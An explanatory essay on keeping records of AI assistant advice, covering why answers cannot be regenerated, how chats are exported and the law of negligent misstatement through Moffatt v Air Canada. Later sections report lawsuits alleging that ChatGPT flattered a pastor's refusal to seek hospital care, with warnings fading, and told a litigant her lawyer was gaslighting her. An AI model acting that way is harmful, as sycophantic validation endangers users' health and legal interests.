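# Should AI Assistants Help Users Keep Records of the Advice They Relied On?

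## What remains after an assistant gives advice

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about medicines, savings, tenancy disputes and trouble at work, and some of them act on the answers. A doctor writes notes and a lawyer keeps a file, so a patient or client who comes to harm can usually find out later what the professional advised. Someone who relied on an assistant may have nothing similar. An advice record, kept by the user, shows what they asked, what the assistant answered and when, the sources for the answer, and what the user then did. The companies that make assistants could build in features that help users keep one.

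Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric or medical history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood chloride appeared to be 126 mmol/L, against a normal range of 98 to 108, because the laboratory's test mistakes high levels of bromide, a chemically similar ion, for chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, far above the reference range's upper limit of 7.3. During his first day on the ward he began hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic. He recovered over a three-week stay.

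As his mind cleared, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide, which he bought online, in place of table salt.

The doctors had no access to the man's ChatGPT log and wrote that "we will never be able to know with certainty" what he had read. From the timeline, they could tell only that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought the passage was probably about another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, it included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This is fair evidence that the model would mention bromide in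 answer to a question with no context, but it doesn't show whether the man had mentioned food, whether he saw a warning, or what he asked next.

Press accounts filled the gap in different ways. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* (2025) kept to the man's own report of the exchange. Gizmodo's *Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis* said he had apparently learned that the swap was safe, though nothing in the case report corresponds to the word "safe". Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* (2026) said that the chatbot suggested the swap and that the doctors' test question was about removing chloride from the diet, but the question they reported asking did not mention diet. These details would matter in a dispute over who was at fault. OpenAI referred Live Science to its written terms of use, which survive whether or not the answer does, and which tell users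 not to rely on output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice.

### Why asking again does not recover the answer

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports the results of repeatedly sending identical prompts to two small, older models. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Even at zero, which should remove most of the randomness, one of the models still gave distinct outputs in about a quarter of runs.

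Rewording an answer does no harm if the advice stays the same, so consistency is better judged by whether a reader would do the same thing after either answer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 answered the questions in early July 2026, then answered them again, identically worded, in fresh conversations about ten days later. Respiratory physicians, who did not know which model had written each answer, counted a pair of answers as consistent if both would lead a patient to the same action. ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94.0% of questions, Gemini on 89.3% and Grok on 84.7%. Outright contradictions were rare, at one, three and five pairs respectively. The other inconsistent pairs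 differed in urgency, medication advice or something else that could change what a patient did.

So asking the question again gives a good guess at the gist of the first answer, and a user who has lost the original may as well try it. But people go looking for an old answer when it has hurt them. If the harmful answer was unusual, asking again will most likely produce the ordinary, better answer, and the user will look mistaken or dishonest. A matching second answer doesn't prove that the advice was sound either, since a model can repeat the same unsafe recommendation, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

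Answers to the same question also vary outside medicine. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) repeatedly asked Claude 4.7 whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites use, makes a site safe. One answer listed two guarantees, encryption and a check on the site's domain name, while another described encryption as the only guarantee. Graders gave both at least 9 out of 10. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) ran the same request for money advice five times per person and found that the recommended amounts varied, mostly because the model wrote new advice each time.

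The person asking may change too. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) audits AI financial advice using real people's answers to the same question about risk tolerance on two occasions. People do not always give the same answer, and an adviser that follows their answers closely will recommend a different portfolio when they differ. Someone who asks about shares again after losing money in them will probably describe their risk tolerance differently.

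An answer also depends on the earlier messages in the conversation, which are all part of the model's input. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that recurred across 100 conversations with Llama 3.1, an older open model, and found that some got different answers in different conversations. To repeat a question faithfully, a user would have to repeat everything said before it.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can also draw on information from outside the conversation, including past chats, saved details, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. What its memory holds changes over time. The same prompt can therefore come with different background information when two people type it into their own accounts, or when one person types it on two dates. For example, a user who mentions an injury between those dates may get a second answer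 that takes it into account. ChatGPT can list personal sources beneath a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Xiao and colleagues switched memory off where they could and opened a new conversation each time, so answers probably vary more in ordinary use than in their tests.

Finally, the model that gave the advice may no longer be available. OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* that it would withdraw GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and the GPT-5.1 models followed on 11 March. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations with the withdrawn models now default to newer ones, so a user who reopens last year's chat and types "are you sure?" gets a reply from a different model. Outside researchers can sometimes still reach an old model through the API, the interface for software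 developers, but that access ends too. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 there on 11 December 2026, and the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on 14 January 2027.

A model can also change while keeping its name. In January 2026 OpenAI altered the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant without changing its name. The name "ChatGPT" is even less specific. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6 came to the Chat tab, which is meant for ordinary conversation, in October 2026. Subscribers on the Plus plan and above got GPT-6 Sol, while people on the free and cheapest plans got GPT-6 Luna. Outsiders cannot see all of this. Xiao and colleagues could check only the model name on the screen, so they declined to attribute the differences between their two rounds to chance alone.

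### The copies that may exist

Nobody can regenerate an answer, so the only record of the advice is whatever copies remain. There are up to six, and different people control them. Below, "provider" means the company that makes and runs the assistant.

| Copy | Where it sits | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible history | The list of past chats in the user's account | The user, within limits that an employer may set on a work account |
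| Server copy | The provider's computers | The provider |
| Exported file | Wherever the user saves it | The user, once the provider or employer has released it |
| Shared link | A page that the provider hosts | The user can delete the link, but not copies that others have made |
| Screenshot | The user's phone or computer | The user |
| Recollection | The user's memory | Nobody else can check it |

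The chat history a user sees is a view of what the provider stores, and deleting something there may not remove every trace of it. OpenAI keeps saved memories separately from chats, so a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. The company may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. How long providers keep whole conversations varies by company and by setting.

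An export gives the user a file, but only on request. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the export can take up to seven days to arrive and that the download link expires after 24 hours. An export cannot recover chats the user has already deleted. Users who move a personal account into a company's workspace may also lose the ability to open an earlier export link or request a new export.

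Records can be harder to get from work accounts. OpenAI offers no self-service export in its Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces and refers users to the workspace owner. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the account's Primary Owner exports the data of the whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *How can I export my Claude data*. An employee who followed an assistant's advice about a grievance or a contract may therefore have to ask the employer for the conversation, and the employer may be the other side in the dispute.

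A shared link is often not a permanent copy of a conversation, though it looks like one. A link from a personal ChatGPT account is a snapshot, but according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a workspace account can include messages added after the user shared it. Neither kind of link includes the list of memory sources. Users can delete a shared link, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*, anyone who has imported the conversation into their own account can still read it.

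A screenshot is the quickest copy to make and gives the user the most control. That control is also a weakness, because an opponent can suggest that the user cropped or edited the image. A screenshot also shows only what fitted on the screen. The man with bromide poisoning had only his recollection of the advice, which he gave to his doctors while recovering from psychosis.

### What a record contains, and why people disagree about keeping one

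The core of an advice record is the full transcript of the conversation. The record also includes the date and time, the names of the assistant and model shown to the user, any files the user supplied, the sources the answer relied on, and some evidence of what the user did next. In the bromide case, a transcript would have shown whether the answer concerned food or cleaning. The model's name would have shown whether ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 wrote it, and comparing the date with the sodium bromide receipt would have helped connect the answer to what the user did. No record will be complete, because the user cannot see everything that shaped a reply, but the transcript alone would have answered most of the doctors' remaining questions.

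Three legal concepts affect what happens to a record once it exists. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from third parties, which can include the assistant's provider. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. A preservation duty forbids destroying relevant records once a lawsuit is under way or expected, so a user who deletes chats after a dispute becomes serious may be violating it.

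The dispute is about whether a record does its owner more good than harm. With one, a user can take the exact words to a doctor or an accountant, find a mistake before it gets worse, complain to the company, and show a court what they relied on. But the same record holds whatever the user typed when frightened, angry or in the wrong, and an opponent or a prosecutor can use it as evidence against them. In the bromide case, a transcript might have shown either that ChatGPT recommended a poison as a seasoning or that the man was reading about cleaning products and ignored a warning. Those who favour keeping less can also point to the medical details, family troubles and other people's secrets that end up in these conversations. Not keeping a record protects the user only if the provider's copy is gone too.

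## What a person must prove to recover for careless advice

An advice record matters most to someone who has lost money by following the advice and wants to recover it. A client who paid for the advice can usually sue for breach of contract. Without a contract, the usual claim in common-law countries is negligent misstatement, which American and Canadian courts call negligent misrepresentation. Claimants must prove that the adviser owed them a duty of care, made a false or misleading statement, and was careless in making it, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The claim fails unless they show that each of these points is more likely true than not.

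This claim covers financial loss. Someone who becomes ill after following bad advice, like the man with bromide poisoning, would normally sue in ordinary negligence, where courts find a duty more readily, but would still have to show what the advice was.

### When words create a duty of care

English courts long refused to compensate people for money lost through careless words unless there was a contract, a fraud, or a relationship of special trust such as that between trustee and beneficiary. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, changed this in *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, reported in 1964. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a customer, Easipower, and was itself liable for the cost. Its bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, whether Easipower was financially sound. Hedley Byrne relied on Heller's favourable reference and lost £17,000.

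The judges held that a bank in Heller's position could owe a duty to a stranger, although Heller itself was not liable because it had given a disclaimer. Berns's 1980s article *The Expanding Domain of Negligent Misstatement* quotes Lord Reid, who said the duty exists when the person asking reasonably trusts the other to take care, and the other knows or ought to know that the person is relying on the answer. Lord Devlin asked whether the speaker had assumed responsibility for the statement, openly or by implication. In the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), Lord Wilson still called this assumption of responsibility the foundation of liability.

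A careless statement can reach many people besides the one who asked for it. In the House of Lords case *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, and then taken it over. Caparo alleged that it had relied on accounts that Fidelity's auditors had carelessly approved, and that these showed a profit of £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The judges assumed this was true and considered only whether the auditors owed Caparo a duty of care.

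The House of Lords held that they did not. The maker of a statement was liable only to "a known recipient for a specific purpose", and only if the maker knew of that purpose and the recipient relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could exercise their collective rights at company meetings, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. It did not matter that Fidelity's falling share price had made it an obvious takeover target.

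When courts decide whether someone owes a duty of care in a new situation, they prefer to compare it with situations in which they have already found a duty. This makes it hard to predict how they will treat a new kind of adviser. Lawyers long thought *Caparo* laid down a three-part test: the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be close enough, and liability must be fair. Lord Wilson pointed out in *Steel* that the judges in *Caparo* had not endorsed that test. Lord Bridge thought closeness and fairness too vague to be practical tests, and Lord Oliver thought the search for a single formula hopeless.

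Many American courts start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1977 summary of the law that isn't binding in a state until its courts adopt it. Tennessee courts have adopted it, and so have Arizona's, according to *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a guide to Arizona law. The section applies to people who, in the course of business or with money at stake, supply false information to guide others in their business transactions. They are liable for financial loss if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information and the other person justifiably relied on it. As in *Caparo*, liability is limited. It normally extends only to people the supplier means to guide, or knows the recipient means to guide, and only to the intended transaction or one much like it.

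Under these rules, a claimant has a stronger case if they made clear why they were asking. Suppose one user asks a bank's chatbot how early repayment works in general, and another asks whether repaying a particular loan on Friday will trigger a fee. The second user's transcript helps show that the bank could have known who was relying on the answer and for what. A court would still have to decide whether the bank "knows" what a customer types into its chatbot.

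### Written answers, spoken answers and answers passed on

In Australia, *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council* (1981) is the leading case on official information. According to Doyles Arbitration Lawyers' *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council*, a buyer's solicitor asked the council, orally and on a standard written form, whether any road-widening proposals affected a property. The council carelessly answered that there were none. The Queensland Court of Appeal's *Central Highlands Regional Council v Geju Pty Ltd* (2018) restated the High Court's ruling as a duty to take care over the certificate that the council gave the solicitor. One of the High Court judges in *Shaddock* reasoned that a public body that regularly supplies information for serious purposes lets people know that it will take care over it.

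The ruling in *Shaddock* covers a written reply and does not settle whether a claimant with only a telephone answer could recover. In *Tidman v Reading Borough Council* (1994), an English judge rejected a claim by someone who had sought planning advice only by telephone and had given the officer very little information. The judge found no duty of care, partly because he was concerned that councils would otherwise stop helping callers. He also thought the council could expect someone with an important question to take it further. The problem in *Tidman* was the informality of the inquiry, which even a perfect recording of the call would not have fixed. A typed conversation with a chatbot is written, but it can be just as casual.

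Someone who receives an answer second-hand has a weaker claim. In *Geju*, a council gave the solicitors for some landowners a certificate that wrongly described the owners' rural land as industrial. An estate agent later gave a copy to the man behind the company that bought the land. The trial judge awarded the company $852,205.50, but the Queensland Court of Appeal set the award aside because the earlier cases did not support a duty to anyone other than the person the council gave the certificate to.

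The result can differ when a document is plainly meant for others. McCullough Robertson's *Council held liable for negligent misstatement in planning certificate* describes a case in which the council accepted that it owed a duty to prospective buyers over any planning certificate attached to a contract of sale. A person who acts on a chatbot answer forwarded by a friend looks more like the buyer in *Geju*, so the record should show who asked the question as well as the answer.

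### A false statement, carelessly made

A client with a professional's letter can produce it as evidence, but a chatbot user without a transcript may be unable to prove the chatbot made the false statement, since it may answer differently when asked again.

Berns notes that the court in *Shaddock* extended the duty to omissions, so silence can be a misstatement where people have learned from past practice to read it as "nothing to report". An answer that lists two exceptions to a rule but omits a third could mislead in a similar way. A user who saves only the sentence they acted on would lose the evidence that the answer left something out.

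The person must prove carelessness separately, because a careful adviser can still be wrong. Berns describes a New Zealand estate agent who relied on his listing notes and told a buyer that a house was on the sewer. The court held him liable because a "mushroom" in the back yard should have alerted him to a septic tank. A record of what he told the buyer would not have shown this carelessness. With a chatbot, the corresponding evidence is how the company built and tested it, what information the company supplied, and whether earlier customers had complained. The user will rarely have any of this.

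### Reliance without checking

*Steel* shows how a claimant can lose even when the statement was plainly false and careless. Jane Steel, a Glasgow solicitor, acted for a company that was selling one of three units in a business park. The lender, Northern Rock, held security over all three and had agreed to release one for £495,000 while keeping its security over the other two. At 5 pm on the day before the sale, Steel emailed the lender that the whole loan was being paid off, which nobody had told her, and attached documents that would release all three units.

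The next morning, the manager with authority to approve the release read her email and forwarded it for action one minute after receiving it, without reading the attachments or checking the file. Northern Rock signed, and the borrower later went into liquidation. The lender put its loss at almost £370,000. By the time Steel gave evidence, seven years after the email, she could not remember sending it or explain the mistake, and the email was the only reliable evidence of what she had told the lender.

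The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim. Northern Rock knew the terms of its own agreement and had probably proposed them, and its staff could have checked them in moments. Lord Wilson knew of no case in which a court had held anyone responsible for a careless misstatement about something wholly within the other side's knowledge. He also presumed that it was inappropriate to rely on the opposing party's solicitor unless the claimant could show otherwise. Whether reliance was reasonable therefore also affects whether the speaker owed a duty of care, since a speaker who can reasonably expect the other side to check has not taken responsibility for the answer.

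In an earlier case about company accountants, quoted in *Steel*, Lord Justice Neill suggested also asking whether the claimant used, or should have used, their own judgement, and whether they sought, or should have sought, independent advice. These questions are harder for businesses dealing at arm's length than for consumers. A tenant who asks a letting agency's chatbot about a notice period, while holding a lease that states it, is somewhat like Northern Rock. But Northern Rock had helped to write the terms it failed to check, and a court would probably expect less of a private tenant reading someone else's legal drafting.

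Claimants must also show that they relied on this statement and not on another source. An American court that followed section 552 held that creditors who had relied on an auditor's figures must show that they got those figures from the audit report itself. For a chatbot user, the order of events can settle the point, since someone who paid a deposit before asking the chatbot did not pay because of its answer.

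### Loss that follows from the reliance

Claimants then have to show what they would have done if the statement had been correct, and how much better off they would have been. The trial judge in *Geju* found that the buyer would have made inquiries and not bought the land if the certificate had shown the land's true zoning. He measured the loss as the price paid minus what the land was worth, and deducted a settlement the buyer had already obtained from its own solicitors.

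Lord Wilson remarked in *Steel* that the parties might well have argued about whether the email caused the lender's loss. Later in 2007 the borrower sold the other two units, and Northern Rock provided letters that helped those sales proceed. One might expect a lender that still believed it had security over the units to enforce it, but there was no evidence that Northern Rock tried. The judge called these events a mystery. A few notes made at the time by the lender's staff might have settled the question either way.

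### What a disclaimer does to the claim

The advertising agents' claim failed because Heller gave its reference "without responsibility". *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* adds that the inquiry was also made on that understanding. Both sides therefore knew the terms before anyone relied on the reference.

A disclaimer can defeat a claim in two ways. It may show that the speaker never accepted responsibility, so no duty arose. It may also make reliance unreasonable, because the listener had notice that the speaker would not take responsibility for the answer. The two are closely linked. Lord Wilson found it difficult to imagine that a speaker had assumed responsibility for a statement unless the listener could reasonably rely on it and the speaker could reasonably foresee that they would.

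Courts have not always given disclaimers effect. Berns collects several examples:

- In an Australian case of 1968, Chief Justice Barwick doubted that a disclaimer would always work, since the duty is one that the law imposes.
- In *Yianni v Edwin Evans & Sons* (1981), a valuer reported on a house for a building society and stated that the report was for the society's use only. The court still held the valuer liable to the home buyer, who had borrowed from the society and relied on the report indirectly.
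- In *BT Australia v Raine & Horne* (1983), the court read a specific disclaimer narrowly, so that it did not protect a valuer against the third party for whose benefit the client had obtained the valuation.

In the two valuation cases, the valuer could easily have predicted that the person who lost money would rely on the valuation, and the courts were reluctant to let a disclaimer outweigh that. The House of Lords similarly held in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) that surveyors owed a duty to home buyers even though their contracts were with the lenders. A clear disclaimer, attached to the answer and seen by the person who asked, is still a serious obstacle to recovery.

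An advice record should include the disclaimer as the user saw it. A notice beside the answer, a sentence inside it and a clause in terms accepted a year earlier give different degrees of warning. A company can usually produce its standard wording but may be less able to show what appeared on a particular customer's screen.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

All five elements came up in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and Moffatt asked its chatbot about them. According to the reply, customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could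 claim the reduced rate by submitting a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to an Air Canada page headed "Bereavement travel". According to that page, which contradicted the chatbot's answer, the airline did not accept requests made after travel was complete.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98, and on 16 November bought one home for $845.38. They applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, which by the tribunal's dates was a day before the flight home, although Lenczner Slaght's *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway* (2024) puts the request after the travel. The airline refused to pay. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that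 the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt had also telephoned the airline on 11 November. By their account, an agent told them that the reduced fare would be about $380 for each flight. There was no evidence on whether the agent had mentioned claiming the reduced fare after travel. If the agent had explained the real rule before Moffatt booked, Moffatt would have found it much harder to show reasonable reliance on the chatbot. The only evidence of the call was Moffatt's account, whereas the screenshot showed what the chatbot had said.

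Moffatt had no lawyer and did not call the claim negligent misrepresentation, but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as such. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

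Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another, and he found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. This is consistent with *Steel*, because Northern Rock had the correct information in its own file, whereas Moffatt would have had to find it on the website of the company that had just given them the wrong answer.

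On causation, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if they had known they would pay full fare. He based this on Moffatt's conduct, including investigating the fares and then pursuing the refund as the chatbot had described. Air Canada also tried to rely on terms in its tariff, its standard conditions for passengers, but did not produce them. Rivers held that a party could not prove a contract term just by asserting what it was.

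He then set the damages by comparing what Moffatt paid with what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,630.36 |
| Reduced fare | $380.00 | $380.00 | |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 | |
| Sales tax on the reduced price | $22.11 | $58.13 | |
| Price that Moffatt should have paid | $474.23 | $505.25 | $979.48 |
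| Damages | | | $650.88 |

The decision contains two arithmetic errors. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, and the reduced price of the outward flight adds up to $464.23. Correcting both errors would have raised the damages to $670.88. Rivers also reduced Moffatt's own calculation from $880.36 to $870.36, but the ticket prices show that Moffatt had subtracted correctly.

The award depended partly on what was said in a telephone call. Moffatt took the $380 fare discussed in the call to be the whole price of each flight, while Rivers took it to exclude taxes and charges, which came to $209.48 over the two flights. A note of the call might have settled the point. Rivers accepted the $380 figure itself because Air Canada was best placed to prove its own fares and had offered no other number. When a party fails to produce relevant evidence without a good explanation, a tribunal may infer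 that the evidence would not have helped that party.

Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. It got no credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, because Moffatt denied accepting it and the airline had no evidence otherwise.

*Moffatt* is a limited precedent. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. It can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and it decided this case without an oral hearing, so the airline never cross-examined Moffatt about the telephone call. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regretted that Rivers gave so little explanation for finding the airline careless, and suggested that it might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. He also noted that Air Canada did not appear to rely on any website disclaimer, and cited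 a report that the chatbot was not built with AI. Lenczner Slaght raised the possibility that another company had supplied the chatbot, which would have led to an argument about whether that company owed Moffatt anything.

The case is therefore good evidence that a business will struggle to deny responsibility for the chatbot on its own website. It is much weaker evidence about a claim against the maker of a general assistant, because no airline ticket or similar sale connects the maker with the user's loss.

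### Does a transcript with an ignored warning defeat its owner?

Some users will worry that a full transcript will help the other side by showing every warning they scrolled past, and in some cases it will. If the answer warned that an investment could not be sold for five years, and the user bought it and now complains that they cannot sell, the transcript will probably end the claim. A message in which the user wrote that they had already decided would also be damaging, because it suggests that they did not rely on the advice.

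But a user without a transcript is seldom better off. The claimant must prove that the false statement was made, and will have trouble doing so without a record of the words. The company can describe its standard warnings from its own files, and may have a copy of the conversation.

A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes is weaker evidence against the user than a specific warning about the thing that went wrong. A caution at the start of a conversation may also count for less if the assistant later gave a firm, detailed instruction without repeating it, and only the full transcript would show this. Moffatt's screenshot included the link to the page with the correct rule. Air Canada treated that link as the answer to the claim, but Moffatt still won. In the valuation cases that Berns describes, an express disclaimer did not protect the valuers.

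A claimant who was somewhat careless may still recover damages. In many places, a court can reduce the damages if it finds contributory negligence, meaning that the claimant was partly at fault. The trial judge in *Geju* considered contributory negligence but found that the buyer had not been at fault.

Users are better off disclosing the warning than cutting it out. If the company produces the rest of the conversation, the user's honesty will come into question along with their claim. A claimant who withholds part of a transcript without a good reason also risks the same inference that Rivers drew against Air Canada. A user who reads the whole conversation before suing may discover that the claim is weak while it is still cheap to drop.

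### What each part of the record can prove

A record of advice cannot prove a duty of care, which is a legal judgement about the relationship between the parties, but it can supply relevant facts, such as who asked and for what purpose. It usually will not prove carelessness either, because the evidence is with whoever built or ran the system, and a claimant may have to obtain it through discovery. The record is most useful for proving the other three elements.

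| Element | What an advice record can supply | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The name of the company and chatbot, the user's statement of purpose, and any disclaimer as it appeared on screen | That the law imposes a duty |
| False or misleading statement | The full transcript with its date, and a source showing the correct position at that date | What was said in any conversation that nobody recorded |
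| Carelessness | Contradictions between the answer and the company's own pages, and any later admission, such as Air Canada's email | Usually, how the company designed, tested and corrected the system |
| Reasonable reliance | The warnings and links that the user saw, any checks they made, and the dates of the answer and of the action | Whether a court will think that they should have checked further |
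| Loss caused by the reliance | Receipts, contracts, quotes for the alternatives, and a note made at the time of why the user acted | For certain, what the user would have done with the correct answer |

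## Claims against the companies that make general assistants

Jake Moffatt was an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about its own fares. An airline can predict that a person asking about bereavement fares is about to buy a ticket. The companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sell no flights and did not write the fare rules. They answer questions on every subject and play no part in what the user does next, so it is harder to show that they knew who would rely on an answer and for what purpose.

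Users often supply that information themselves. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI, uploaded X-rays and laboratory results to ChatGPT, according to his lawyers' initial court filing, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). ChatGPT's memory feature also kept notes on his illnesses and his faith for use in later chats. He was also a paying customer once he bought a subscription in June 2025, although he was paying for access to an assistant and not for advice on a particular decision.

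The provider can also point to the terms that the user accepted. OpenAI has argued in court that its users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Its usage policies also forbid using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to a Law360 report summarised in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. In the chat window, Winters's lawyers found only a small label that read, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info."

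The disclaimers in an assistant's terms and labels are weaker than the one that protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, which came with the reference and covered only that reference. A user may have accepted the terms years before the answer that harmed them, and the label is the same for a recipe and a drug dose. But the provider can still use these disclaimers to dispute both its duty of care and the user's reliance.

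The terms in force at the time of a conversation also matter. Winters's lawyers and the insurer Nippon Life, which is suing OpenAI separately, both date the ban on tailored professional advice to 29 October 2025, after the conversations at the centre of their cases began. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), a commentary on the insurer's case, dates the change to October 2024, which would mean the ban was already in force. The complaints agree with each other and give an exact day, so their date is more likely to be right. A user could avoid this kind of dispute by saving a dated copy of the terms with the conversation. Other providers write and revise their own terms, so a claim against one of them would start from those.

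Finally, many people who follow bad advice from an assistant lose only money, for example by overpaying tax or missing a filing deadline. Common-law courts are most reluctant to compensate this kind of loss. Winters did not face this problem because he was physically injured.

### The Florida pastor

Winters, who is 55, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in July 2026. He had started using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, two years earlier for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT's reply included advice to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result without suggesting he see a doctor and offered to help with a treatment plan. By March it was giving him supplement doses for the morning, midday and evening.

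In June 2025 he began to have dizzy spells, one of them during a sermon. Emergency staff examined him that day and thought he was stable. He took leave and spent most of his time in a recliner. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep resting. According to the complaint, it told him his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

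On 13 July he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots blocked arteries in his lungs. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had described the tenderness as "not something dangerous". His doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he had been moving so little.

His lawyers could reconstruct this because the conversations survived. They plotted his use of ChatGPT over time against the number of replies that recommended a healthcare professional, and allege that such warnings became less frequent as he used it more and eventually stopped. But their own account also says that in June 2025 one reply mentioned seeing a neurologist and another referred to taking medication "with a skilled provider". A court would need the full transcript to judge whether these were real warnings, because that depends on their context.

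Other facts may help OpenAI. Winters's wife is a registered nurse, and people around him were urging him to see a doctor. His doctors also thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, the clots may have started before he started staying in the recliner, which would make it harder to blame them on advice to stay still. But it would strengthen the argument that the replies kept him away from doctors who could have found the clots in time. The dates of the messages, compared with his medical records, are the best evidence on both points.

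The complaint makes eight claims, and negligent misstatement is not one of them:

- Two claims of strict product liability, for a defective design and for inadequate warnings.
- Two matching claims of negligence.
- A further negligence claim based on laws against practising medicine without a licence.
- A claim under California's unfair competition law.
- A claim that Altman personally took charge of safety testing before GPT-4o's release and did it carelessly.
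- A claim that the chatbot invaded Winters's privacy by interfering with his ability to think for himself.

Some of the complaint's drafting is weak. One of the two licensing laws took effect around 1 January 2026, months after the embolism, so that claim will have to rest on the older general ban on unlicensed medicine. It also seeks damages "recoverable as successors-in-interest", a phrase for people suing on behalf of someone who has died, though Winters is alive.

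OpenAI replied publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*. No ruling has been reported, so the claims in the case remain allegations.

### Nippon Life and advice given to someone else

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's complaint concerns what ChatGPT did for Graciela Dela Torre, who had sued the insurer after it stopped her disability benefits. They settled in January 2024, and the court dismissed her case in a way that barred her from bringing it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her she could not.

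Nippon Life (2026) alleged that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and was told that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the judge refused in February 2025. By the insurer's count, she filed 21 motions in the first case and 44 motions, demands and similar papers in a second, all with ChatGPT's help. The insurer is seeking $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

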